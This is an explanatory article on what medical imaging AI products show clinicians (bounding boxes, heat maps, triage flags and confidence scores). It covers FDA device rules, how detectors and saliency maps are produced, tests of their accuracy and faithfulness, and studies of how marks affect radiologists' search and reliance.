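# Bounding boxes, colour-coded triage and confidence scores in medical imaging AI: which explanations clinicians can use

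## What imaging AI shows a clinician, and what counts as an explanation

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, and passes a result to a clinician, usually a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading them). Most current products rely on deep learning, in which developers train a neural network, a large stack of adjustable calculations, on many labelled images until its outputs match the labels well. The network then gives a result for a new image without reasons, and nobody can simply read the reasons from its millions of internal numbers. The clinician sees only what is displayed, which may be a mark on the image, a colour, a place in the reading queue, a number or some text. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research on methods that help people understand or check such results.

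A patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and software flags a pneumothorax on the right side of the chest radiograph, where air has leaked into the space around the lung and the lung has partly collapsed. The software could draw a box around the top of the right lung, overlay a heat map with the strongest colour there, put a red label beside the patient's name in the list of examinations waiting for a radiologist, or display "87%". It could also describe the finding in words: "Thin pleural line at the top of the right lung, with no lung markings beyond it."

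The box and the heat map show where the finding is. The red label shows how urgent the case is, which may be all a radiologist with forty unread films needs at that moment. The confidence score is harder to interpret. It rates how likely a pneumothorax is, but it is a probability only if the developer has calibrated it, so that about 87 of every 100 cases scored 87% really have the condition. Doctors also describe the size of a pneumothorax in per cent, so a hurried reader could mistake an 87% chance of a small leak for a lung that has almost completely collapsed. The display therefore needs a separate score for severity.

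Only the sentence gives a reason for the result, because it names features that the radiologist can look for on the film. That reason may still have little to do with how the network reached the result. The sentence is also the rarest of the five in practice. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), the US regulator had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model by September 2026.

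### Device types and the rule against marks on triage

Regulation determines much of what a clinician sees. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to clear imaging AI before sale, normally through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) sorts the products that interpret images into five types, whose abbreviations are all based on CAD, for computer-aided detection.

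| Type | When it acts | What the clinician gets |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (CADt) | Before anyone reads the examination | A flag on the whole examination, no mark on the image |
| Detection (CADe) | During reading | Marks on suspicious regions |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | During reading | A score or category, without a search for lesions across the examination |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | During reading | Marks plus a score or category |
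| Autonomous (CADa) | In place of a clinician's reading | A finished result |

When they wrote, autonomous reading was used only to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes.

Triage products do not mark a location on the image because the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, online edition) defines triage software as a device that notifies clinicians of time-sensitive images and "does not mark, highlight, or direct users' attention to a specific location". The device also may not remove any case from the reading queue. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) evaluated two cleared products for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. With these products, a positive result sends the radiologist a notification, and the display shows one yes-or-no flag for the whole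 CT examination, which can contain hundreds of image slices.

The software behind such a flag can often produce a location. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested three FDA-cleared products for bleeding inside the skull, and the vendors supplied the researchers with images with heat maps or outlines showing the suspected blood. So the rule concerns what the manufacturer may offer the product for, and that use determines what the manufacturer has to prove. Under the federal rules, the maker of detection, diagnosis or combined software has to show that clinicians read better with the device than without it. The maker of triage software has to show that triage works, for instance that clinicians get to urgent images sooner, and has to test the algorithm's accuracy on its own. If a triage product marked the image, it would become a reading aid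 without having been tested for that use.

The FDA defended these boundaries on 1 April 2026, when it refused a partial exemption from 510(k) review for four of the device types. Harrison.ai had petitioned for the exemption on 22 October 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency held that detection and diagnosis devices are not interchangeable, because testing whether software finds lesions takes different methods from testing a score for a lesion the user has already picked out.

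### What the products on the market display

McNamara and colleagues read the public FDA summary of every deep-learning product cleared under the CAD product codes between January 2016 and October 2023. They found 140 clearances for 104 products, covering 37 diseases and conditions. Triage devices made up 59% of the products and detection devices another 19%. The mix of types varied greatly by disease. Breast cancer and bleeding inside the skull had 14 products each, but the breast cancer products spanned four of the five types, while all the bleeding products were for triage.

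Most products gave their main result as a plain yes or no. Numerical scores were less common, and categories such as low, medium and high suspicion were a third as common as scores. The most common entry for explanation was "none", because so many of the products were for triage. Products that did offer an explanation nearly always gave a location. Five products described a finding in words (a "round" lesion, for example), five gave a measurement such as its size, and one retrieved similar images from its training data. No product offered a counterfactual, an altered version of the image that shows what would have changed the AI's result.

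The FDA's list has grown a great deal since that survey. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, compared with 691 on the list in October 2023. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of them, or 76%, and Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, found almost the same share up to December 2025. Neither count can update the 59% figure, because both count authorisations and one product can have many. The manufacturer Aidoc, for example, has 35 entries for six product names. Alshahrani lists 86 entries under the main triage code, and no code for detection or diagnosis software had more. Triage therefore probably remains the largest group among products that interpret images, though its present share is unknown.

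The most common use is different when the field is defined more broadly than in the study by McNamara and colleagues, which left out the general image-processing codes. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that quantitative image analysis, software that measures things, was the most common use, though its share had recently declined. For Europe, *How AI should be used in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024) examined 139 products that carried the CE mark, the European mark of conformity, in September 2022. Of these, 54 were for quantification, 36 for detection, 25 for diagnosis and 18 for triage. Even when the quantification and image-enhancement products are excluded, triage accounts for 23%, well under half the American figure.

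European labels can also leave a clinician unsure what a display is for. In 13 of the 139 cases, the manufacturer's statement of intended use included a disclaimer that contradicted its claim. One chest X-ray product listed suspected findings and showed their locations, but its maker did not intend it as a diagnostic device or as an aid to managing patients.

Few of these displays came to market with published evidence of how they affect readers. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, reviewed the submission summaries of 717 radiology devices and found that 56 (8%) reported a test with a human in the loop and 33 reported prospective testing. The total includes image-processing software, much of which gives clinicians no diagnosis to accept or reject, so the share among reading aids is presumably higher. The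 summaries may also omit tests that manufacturers carried out.

### Whether a location explains a result

The survey counts boxes and heat maps as explanations, which is contentious. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue against this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They consider a heat map over a chest radiograph that a network has classed as pneumonia. The bright area covers lung that a doctor would also want to inspect. That area includes a cloudy patch typical of pneumonia, the edge of the heart, perhaps an artery, and fine textures that come from the X-ray equipment rather than the patient. The map does not show which of these led to the classification, so the doctor has to supply the reason and will tend to assume it is the one a doctor would have had.

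Some networks trained to find pneumothorax, the condition on the radiograph above, learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists. Such a network does well on patients who already have a drain but badly on new patients who need one. A drain often lies close to the air it is there to remove, so a box around that part of the chest doesn't show which of the two the network detected. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) adds that the network may have responded to an artefact no human can see, while the radiologist takes the highlighted pixels for diseased tissue. When the explanation is ambiguous in this way, people usually assume the machine is right, which *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* attributes to confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer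 interpretations that fit what one already believes.

The objection can be stronger for a bounding box. A network trained on boxes that radiologists drew outputs a position and a label together. The position is then a second prediction, which can be wrong even when the label is right, and it does not explain the label.

McNamara and colleagues classify what the clinician sees on screen. Each output conveys either the AI's main prediction or something that supports it, and they count anything that helps a clinician understand or doubt the prediction as explainability. A location, a similar case and a measurement of 2 cm all qualify. They say a location conveys the "where" and leave the "why" and "what" to other displays. The two camps therefore disagree less about what information a box contains than about whether to call it an explanation.

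What counts as an explanation is unsettled even at the FDA. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by FDA staff, defines explainability as a model's ability to translate its internal reasoning into a form humans can understand, yet it lists confidence ratings among those forms, and they translate no reasoning. The 2026 review for radiologists treats uncertainty estimates separately, as a complement to explanation that shows a clinician how reliable a prediction is but not why the model made it. The review compares a bare AI prediction to a pathology report that reads only "Malignant, confidence: 94%", which few doctors would accept as grounds for a serious decision.

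The properties that Lago and colleagues propose to test are more useful than the label. Consistency means that small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation, leave the explanation much the same. Plausibility means that the explanation matches what a human expert would point to. Fidelity, which other authors call faithfulness, means that it matches what the model actually computed. Usefulness is its effect on the clinician's performance. A heat map of influence is meant to describe the model, so fidelity is the property it most needs. A clinician cannot judge fidelity by looking, because a map that lands on the lesion looks the same whether or not the lesion drove the result. A detector's box has to be in the right place and help the clinician, but fidelity doesn't apply to it because it isn't meant to show how the model works.

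Whether marking a location helps depends on the task. A radiologist who has overlooked a small pneumothorax needs only to be shown where to look, because the evidence is visible on the film. The radiologist can see just as quickly that a box over the shoulder blade is wrong. But *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* points out that when a radiologist has already found a breast lesion and must decide on a biopsy, even a very good map only highlights the lesion again. Harrison.ai had argued in its petition that radiologists readily notice faulty output by looking at the images. In Carey's account, the FDA answered that on a screening mammogram a physician often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. On this evidence, marking a location helps clinicians find abnormalities but does little to help them judge what they find, whether or not it is called an explanation.

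### Terms for accuracy and reliance

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a test correctly identifies. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test correctly reports as negative. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) gives the manufacturer's figures for a cleared pulmonary embolism product as 90.6% sensitivity and 89.9% specificity. A radiologist can't judge from these figures alone how far to believe a particular flag. That requires the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the condition, which depends on how common the condition is among the patients scanned. The table applies the product's two figures to 1,000 CT scans in each of three invented populations.

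| Scans with an embolism | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Correctly unflagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 181 | 19 | 81 | 719 | 69% |
| 100 | 91 | 9 | 91 | 809 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 99 | 881 | 15% |

The software is equally good in all three rows, and its flag looks the same on the screen. The flag is right more than two times in three in the top row, but less than one time in six in the bottom row, which is closer to finding a clot by chance on a scan done for another reason.

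All such figures depend on a reference standard, the answer that researchers treat as true. It is sometimes a biopsy result and often another doctor's opinion. In the turnaround study, it was the final diagnosis in the radiologist's own report, and the researchers counted "indeterminate" reports as not positive.

Researchers test how a display affects clinicians with reader studies, in which doctors interpret the same images under different conditions, for example with no AI, with a yes-or-no result, and with the result plus a box. Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Agreement alone cannot establish either, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong result might have made the same mistake unaided. Stronger designs therefore record the doctor's answer before and after the AI's result appears, or compare readings done with and without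 AI. Much overreliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over one's own evidence. This bias can also make a doctor less careful with a scan that triage software did not flag. McNamara and colleagues cite an FDA letter reminding clinicians that triage software for blocked brain arteries cannot rule out a blockage.

### Preference, trust and accuracy

Researchers learn what clinicians prefer by asking them. They measure trust with rating scales, or infer it from how often clinicians follow the AI's advice. They measure accuracy by comparing clinicians' answers with a reference standard. Researchers can mislead readers if they measure one of these and draw conclusions about another, because a finding about one often doesn't hold for the others.

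In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the radiologists interviewed named the heat map and the confidence level as the most essential things for a chest X-ray system to show. One said that the heat map "helps boost my confidence", and another would trust the system more if it could explain how it reached its answer. These comments are good evidence of what radiologists want, but they don't show whether anyone would read a film more accurately. The added confidence may also be unjustified. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) notes that heat maps of influence can raise users' confidence even when they do not reflect how the model reached its decision.

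AI advice can sway experts' diagnoses even when they do not trust it, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi's work. Some doctors reached the right diagnosis only when the advice was right, a dependence that a trust questionnaire would have missed. Explanations can also mislead, even when their content is correct. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment with 85 doctors and medical students, such explanations led users to agree with the AI when its diagnosis was wrong.

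Studies need to report doctors' accuracy separately for cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong. Suppose a display raises doctors' accuracy by 5 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 30 points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, the average effect is a gain of 1.5 points. If researchers fill half of their test set with AI errors, to have enough of them to study, the same display produces an average loss of 12.5 points. Because the average depends on how often the AI is wrong, a hospital needs both separate figures to work out what to expect at its own software's error rate.

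## How a box or heat map is produced, and what it tells the reader

Boxes that look identical on a chest radiograph can come from two different kinds of network. A detector learns from boxes that experts have drawn around lesions, and it outputs boxes. A classifier learns from labels that record only whether each image contains a finding, and it outputs a score for the whole image. Separate software then turns the classifier's internal activity into a heat map and, if the manufacturer wants one, a box.

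### From image to boxes in a detector

To train a detector, developers collect images on which radiologists have drawn a box around every lesion of the relevant kind. RetinaNet, a widely used design, starts with a fixed set of candidate boxes of several sizes and shapes that cover the whole image. Training raises the scores of candidates that lie over a radiologist's box and lowers the scores of the rest. The network also learns to shift and resize promising candidates to fit the lesion.

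A new image then goes through four steps:

1. The network converts the image into grids of features, which record where patterns such as edges and textures occur.
2. It gives each candidate box a score from 0 to 1 and corrects the box's position, width and height. There can be tens of thousands of candidates, nearly all with scores close to 0.
3. The software removes duplicates, because one lesion raises the scores of many neighbouring candidates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains.
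4. The software deletes every box that scores below a cut-off and displays the others.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two boxes each measure 40 by 40 pixels and the second is 10 pixels to the right of the first and 10 pixels lower, they share a square of 30 by 30, or 900 pixels. Each box has 1,600 pixels, so together they cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 900 = 2,300 pixels, and the IoU is 900/2,300, or 0.39. If the software deletes only duplicates with an IoU above 0.5, both boxes stay and the reader sees two marks on one lesion. A lower limit would remove the second box, but it would also delete more boxes that mark a separate lesion beside the first.

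Researchers use the same measure to compare a detector's boxes with an expert's, and they commonly count a box as correct only if the IoU is at least 0.5. If one of the two boxes above were the radiologist's and the other the AI's, the AI would be scored as missing the lesion and making a false mark, even though its box covers the centre of the radiologist's box and clearly points to the same lesion. The same shift lowers the IoU more for small lesions than for large ones. If both boxes were 200 by 200 pixels, the IoU would be 0.82 and the AI's box would count as correct.

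The cut-off in the last step determines how many boxes a clinician sees. The table gives results for a hypothetical detector on 200 radiographs that contain 100 lesions in total.

| Cut-off | Lesions marked | Lesions missed | False marks | False marks per radiograph | Share of marks that are on a lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 0.1 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 82 | 18 | 60 | 0.3 | 58% |
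| 0.3 | 92 | 8 | 160 | 0.8 | 37% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 detects 10 more lesions but also adds 100 false marks. All three rows use the same network, and only a better network could reduce missed lesions and false marks at the same time. Unless the display includes the scores, a box that barely passed the cut-off looks the same as one that scored 0.99.

### From image labels to a heat map

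Boxes drawn by experts are scarce. ChestX-ray14, a public dataset that many research groups use for training, has 112,120 radiographs with labels that software extracted from the written reports. It has only 984 boxes, on 880 of the images, according to *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026). Many developers therefore train a classifier on the labels and then try to recover the location of each finding.

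Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the class activation map, the basis of many later methods. The last stage of the network holds many small grids, one for each visual pattern that the network has learned to recognise. Let fₖ(x, y) be the strength of pattern k at grid position (x, y), and let wₖ be the weight that the network gives this pattern when it scores a particular finding. The map for that finding is

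M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

To get the map's value at a position, the method multiplies the strength of each pattern there by the pattern's weight and adds up the results. Suppose only two patterns respond at a position near the top of the lung: a thin line with strength 3 and weight 2, and a rib edge with strength 4 and weight −0.5. The map's value there is 3 × 2 + 4 × (−0.5) = 4. The values at all positions add up to the network's raw score for the finding, apart from a constant that Zhou and colleagues set to zero, so each value is that position's contribution to the score.

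The patterns in a real network have no names like "thin line". The map adds their contributions together at each position, so it shows how much each position contributed to the score but not which pattern was responsible.

Grad-CAM, a later method that works with more kinds of network, instead weights each pattern by how much the score would change if that pattern became slightly stronger, averaged over the grid (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*). It then sets all negative values on the map to zero, so positions that counted against the finding look the same as those that had no influence.

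These maps start as coarse grids. Zhou and colleagues used grids of 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 positions. Qiu's grid was 7 by 7, so each of its positions covered about 2% of the radiograph, an area larger than many lung nodules. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the image, and the resulting smooth contours make the map look more precise than it is. The software also often rescales each map to its own range of values, so the strongest colour appears somewhere even if the network gave the finding a low score.

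Software turns the map into a box by keeping the positions with values above a threshold and drawing a rectangle around the largest connected region. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 20% of the map's highest value. Qiu started with a threshold at 50% of the map's range, then varied it and compared the results with the 984 radiologist-drawn boxes in ChestX-ray14.

| Map | Threshold | Typical area compared with the radiologist's box | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.1 | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.5 |
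|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 50% | 5.9 times | 53% | 14% |
| Class activation map | 75% | 1.5 times | 59% | 6% |
| Grad-CAM | 50% | 2.8 times | 57% | 12% |
| Grad-CAM | 65% | 1.4 times | 58% | 5% |

The same map can yield a box that fits the lesion's size or one that is several times too large, depending on the threshold the developer picks. Shrinking the boxes to about the right size also made fewer of them reach an IoU of 0.5, because a small box has to be in the right place to do so and most were not. With the same map and threshold, a manufacturer could truthfully report that its boxes locate 59% of lesions or 6%, depending on how much overlap it requires.

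The rule for choosing a region can matter as much. Qiu also drew boxes around the region that contained the map's peak, and around all regions above the threshold together. Across the three rules, the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 varied by about 2 percentage points or less for the two standard maps, but by 22 points for PACE, Qiu's own method. PACE multiplies the class activation map by a second map, which marks places where the radiograph looks unusual compared with the same position on 1,000 others. PACE's maps broke up into separate patches, so the box depended on which patches the rule selected.

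### Why similar boxes deserve different trust

Training penalises a detector for putting a box in the wrong place, but a classifier's training has no penalty for location. If the edge of the heart or a chest drain helps the classifier sort the images, the heat map can be strongest there, and a box drawn from the heat map will mark the same place.

The meaning of the score beside a box also depends on the type of model. A detector's score applies to the contents of that box, while a classifier's score applies to the presence of the finding anywhere on the image, so a correct "87%" from a classifier can appear next to a box in the wrong place.

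Training a network on boxes helps it locate objects more accurately. Zhou and colleagues compared networks of the same basic design on everyday photographs. The one trained on image labels had an error rate of 42.9% for naming and locating objects, compared with 26.7% for the one trained with boxes. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison on chest radiographs in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They scored each method on how well it separated the pixels inside the experts' boxes from those outside, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A RetinaNet trained to find pneumonia scored 0.596, compared with 0.519 for the best of eight heat map methods and 0.160 for the worst. For pneumothorax, a network trained on experts' outlines scored 0.404 and the best heat map scored 0.224.

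Detectors learn to reproduce the boxes that people drew on the training images, and experts draw them differently. Qiu compared two groups of radiologists who outlined the same findings under the same instructions. One group's outlines typically had 68% of the area of the other's. Some AI boxes therefore differ from a radiologist's by no more than radiologists' boxes differ from each other.

A hospital that can't tell how a product makes its boxes should ask the manufacturer whether the network was trained on boxes drawn by experts, and how often its boxes match a lesion at a stated IoU. Boxes derived from a heat map are better treated as a rough guide to the region than as an outline of the lesion.

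### Tests of whether heat maps find the lesion

A comparison by Arun and colleagues shows how little a heat map may add. They averaged all the expert outlines from their training and validation images and used the same resulting picture for every patient. For pneumothorax, this picture scored 0.142. Of the eight heat map methods, only XRAI did significantly better, while three were not significantly different and four were worse. XRAI was also the only method that did better than the average picture for pneumonia.

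Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven heat map methods with radiologists at locating ten kinds of finding on chest radiographs. Two radiologists outlined the findings to provide the reference standard, and three others did the same task as a human benchmark. The researchers measured IoU and hit rate, which is how often the strongest point on the map, or the point a radiologist chose as most representative, lay inside the reference outline. The two measures can differ sharply. In one case of fluid around the lung, the map scored a hit with an IoU of only 0.078.

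Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists'. It generally did worse on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, and it did worst on lung lesions, where its hit rate was 66% below theirs. It had a higher IoU than the human benchmark on two findings that often have vague edges, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), but it did not beat the radiologists' hit rate on any of the ten findings.

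This study shows that an accurate network can still produce an inaccurate map. The network recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an area under the curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the strongest point on the map lay on the device in only 36% of cases.

In a three-dimensional scan, a heat map also has to highlight the right slice. In 2025, *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* reported one radiologist's ratings of 150 Grad-CAM maps, 50 from each of three datasets, made without knowing which method had produced them. The maps came from a conventional 3D network that the study compared with its own method. The radiologist judged that 37 of them highlighted the slice with the lesion and that none accurately marked the lesion's core. One radiologist's ratings of one network can't settle how common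 this is, but the result is poor enough to matter for anyone scrolling through a scan with such an overlay.

The most thorough recent test of location is Qiu's, from October 2026. Many findings occur in much the same part of every chest, so a box can overlap a lesion even if the network hasn't located it. Qiu moved each box that a method had drawn, without resizing it, to a nearby position, a random position or the centre of the image. For an enlarged heart, a fixed box of this size counted as correct every time under the lenient overlap rule, because the heart is always in that area. Boxes from the two standard heat maps did better than their displaced copies on only two to four of the seven other findings in ChestX-ray14.

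The test is possible to pass. Qiu applied it to the radiologists' outlines that Saporta and colleagues had collected, and the radiologists beat their own displaced boxes on four to seven findings out of seven or eight, depending on how Qiu set up the comparison. The standard maps did so on two or three findings in the same collection. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists because it leaves out findings that only one of the two groups had marked. Still, a good part of the accuracy that papers report for heat maps on chest radiographs reflects where disease usually occurs, and would remain without any analysis of the individual patient.

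### Tests of whether heat maps reflect the model

A heat map can highlight the lesion and still misrepresent how the network reached its result. Location tests can't detect this because they compare the map only with a radiologist's drawing.

Arun and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and checked whether the map changed. A map that depends on training should end up at least as different from the original as a map of another patient would be. Five of the eight methods failed this test for pneumothorax and two failed it for pneumonia. XRAI, the best at finding lesions, failed for both conditions. Its maps located the diseased area fairly well but barely changed when the weights were randomised.

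The researchers also trained the same network design twice and compared the heat maps. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the most repeatable method scored 0.643 for pneumothorax and the least repeatable 0.176, compared with 0.976 for networks trained on outlines. Two equally accurate versions of a product could therefore show a radiologist noticeably different heat maps for the same film, and a software update might cause such a change.

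A heat map can also stay the same while the prediction gets worse. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) made subtle changes to chest radiographs and ran them through a commercial vendor's research prototype. The prototype's area under the curve fell by 8.6%, with no effect on the heat map. Two radiologists shown pairs of radiographs correctly identified the altered image less than 45% of the time. The alterations were deliberate, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

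Other researchers hide part of the image and see whether the result changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in text. They divided chest radiographs into small squares, covered one square at a time, and recorded how much covering it changed the model's answer. The heat maps showed how strongly a model weighted each area while producing its answer.

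In three versions of Google's MedGemma, the areas the map emphasised tended to matter slightly less to the answer than other areas did. The correlations between emphasis and importance ran from −0.05 to −0.17, on a scale from −1 to 1. A fourth model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the image, so its map had almost no use of the image to describe. On a second dataset, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.06. The direction of the link is therefore uncertain, but the map did not show which areas the answer depended on in either dataset.

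Conventional classifiers do better. Two trained on chest radiographs passed the location tests in the same study, and Qiu's covering test gave correlations of 0.22 for the class activation map and 0.20 for Grad-CAM on one common network. These correlations are real but weak, so a radiologist who assumes that a bright patch marks the part of the film that decided the result will often be wrong.

A map can locate findings better without being more faithful to the classifier. PACE, Qiu's combined map, produced boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 for 64% of findings, compared with 53% for the class activation map. But its correlation with the covering test was only 0.15, because half of its information comes from a network that was not used in the classification.

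Akter and colleagues found a similar split in October 2026 with a classifier that sorted brain tumours on MRI into three types. They added a training objective that rewards the network when its heat map changes in the same way as the image after a flip or a crop. The share of maps whose strongest point lay in the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. On fidelity, one measure improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Accuracy was about 94% throughout. For pituitary tumours it exceeded 94%, although the map's strongest point lay in the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. Earlier researchers had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from other information in the image, such as which slice of the head it shows. A map that lies outside the tumour could therefore accurately show that the network relies on such information.

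Covering tests can also mislead, because the network was not trained on scans with black squares and the square itself may change its output. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the choice of cover matters for a classifier of breast MRI. They hid areas of each scan in the order the map ranked them, starting with the most important, and tracked the network's confidence. A lower score means the map found areas the network relied on. With very dark squares, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and hiding areas in random order scored 0.355, so the map seemed hardly better than chance. When the researchers instead left the hidden areas out of the network's calculation, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512, and the map was clearly informative.

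This is a reason to distrust any single fidelity figure, including the correlations above, which the researchers measured by covering squares with grey or an average shade. The classifier in the breast study was also right only 57% of the time, so its maps may not be typical. But the tests that replace weights, alter images and retrain networks don't depend on covering anything, and their results are hardly more reassuring. No heat map method has yet passed a broad set of these tests on medical images well enough for a clinician to read its maps as an account of the network's reasoning.

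### What a mark leaves out

Neither a box nor a heat map shows why the region matters. A detector outputs the box's position, a score and perhaps the name of a finding, while a class activation map merges all the patterns the model detected into one value per position.

Boxes and heat maps also leave out findings that the software scored but did not display. With a cut-off of 0.5, a candidate that scored 0.49 is hidden just like one that scored 0.01, though a radiologist might want a second look at the first. Duplicate removal can delete a box around a second lesion. A classifier can produce a separate map for each finding it is trained to detect, and Saporta and colleagues generated maps for all ten of theirs, but a display with room for only one map doesn't show when another diagnosis scored almost as high.

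An unmarked area may still contain an abnormality. The invented detector above left 18 of 100 lesions without a box at a cut-off of 0.5, and a detector does not mark types of finding that its developers did not include. Software that draws a box from a heat map can also leave findings unmarked if it boxes only the largest region. If a patient has fluid around both lungs, the box may enclose only one side, even when the network responded to both.

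## How marks on the image affect clinicians when the AI is right and when it is wrong

A mark affects a reading by changing where the clinician looks. It helps when it lies on a lesion the clinician would have missed. It does harm when it lies on healthy tissue and the clinician believes it, or when it leads the clinician to search the rest of the image less carefully.

### How a mark changes the search

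Radiologists sometimes miss lesions that are plainly visible in hindsight. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978), in *Visual Scanning, Pattern Recognition and Decision-Making in Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, tracked readers' eye movements as they looked for nodules on chest radiographs. In about 30% of the misses, the reader never looked at the nodule. In about 25%, the reader looked at it too briefly to recognise it, and in the other 45%, the reader looked long enough but dismissed it. A mark can prevent most of the misses in which the reader never looked at the lesion. It helps less when the reader has already seen the lesion and dismissed it, although it gives that reader a reason to look again.

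Marks can also make people search less thoroughly. In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012), 47 people with no medical training looked for a target hidden in cloudy visual noise while a camera tracked their eyes. For some of them, a simulated detection system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. When the marks showed where a target might be, people found more targets overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than in searches without marks. They also looked at a smaller share of the picture.

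If marks help readers find marked lesions but make them miss more unmarked ones, the net effect depends on how many lesions the software marks. Suppose readers find 80% of lesions unaided, but with the software they find 95% of the lesions it marks and 60% of those it doesn't. Out of 100 lesions, they would find about 86 if the software marked 75, but about 78 if it marked only 50, which is fewer than the 80 they would find unaided.

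Radiologists' eye movements change in a similar way. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography*, Gommers and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without a real AI system. Half of the women had breast cancer. With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area, compared with 11.1% without it, and they spent longer on the areas that contained a lesion. Their area under the curve rose from 0.94 to 0.97, and their reading time hardly changed. These averages don't show how the narrower search affects radiologists when the software overlooks a cancer. The system also gave each examination a score, so the marks may not account for the whole change.

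In a survey led by Del Gaizo (2026) about software that detects bleeding inside the skull, a minority of radiologists said they looked less closely after a negative AI result.

Marks don't reliably save time. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025) tested real AI marks on 100 MRI scans of the brain's arteries. Two radiologists, one with 2 years of experience in brain imaging and the other with 13, looked for aneurysms, weak spots where an artery bulges. They read every scan twice, about 40 days apart, once unaided and once with a second copy of the scan on which the software had outlined possible aneurysms in red. Both took longer with the AI. The junior radiologist found 83% of the aneurysms with the AI and 78% without it, but the difference was not significant. The senior radiologist found 87% either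 way.

The software found only 35 of the 47 aneurysms (74%), fewer than either radiologist found unaided. A mark can raise sensitivity only for lesions that the software detects and the reader would have missed, and there were few of these. In an experiment reported in June 2024 on the same type of scan, readers at every level of experience were significantly faster with AI. But the software's false alarms swayed them, and inexperienced readers then recommended more aggressive follow-up. Faster reading may therefore mean that readers are checking less.

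### Boxes with right and wrong advice

In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared bounding boxes with another type of explanation, when the AI's advice was right and when it was wrong. They recruited 220 physicians in the United States, 132 in radiology and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters were still in specialist training. Each physician read eight chest radiographs online between April and September 2022.

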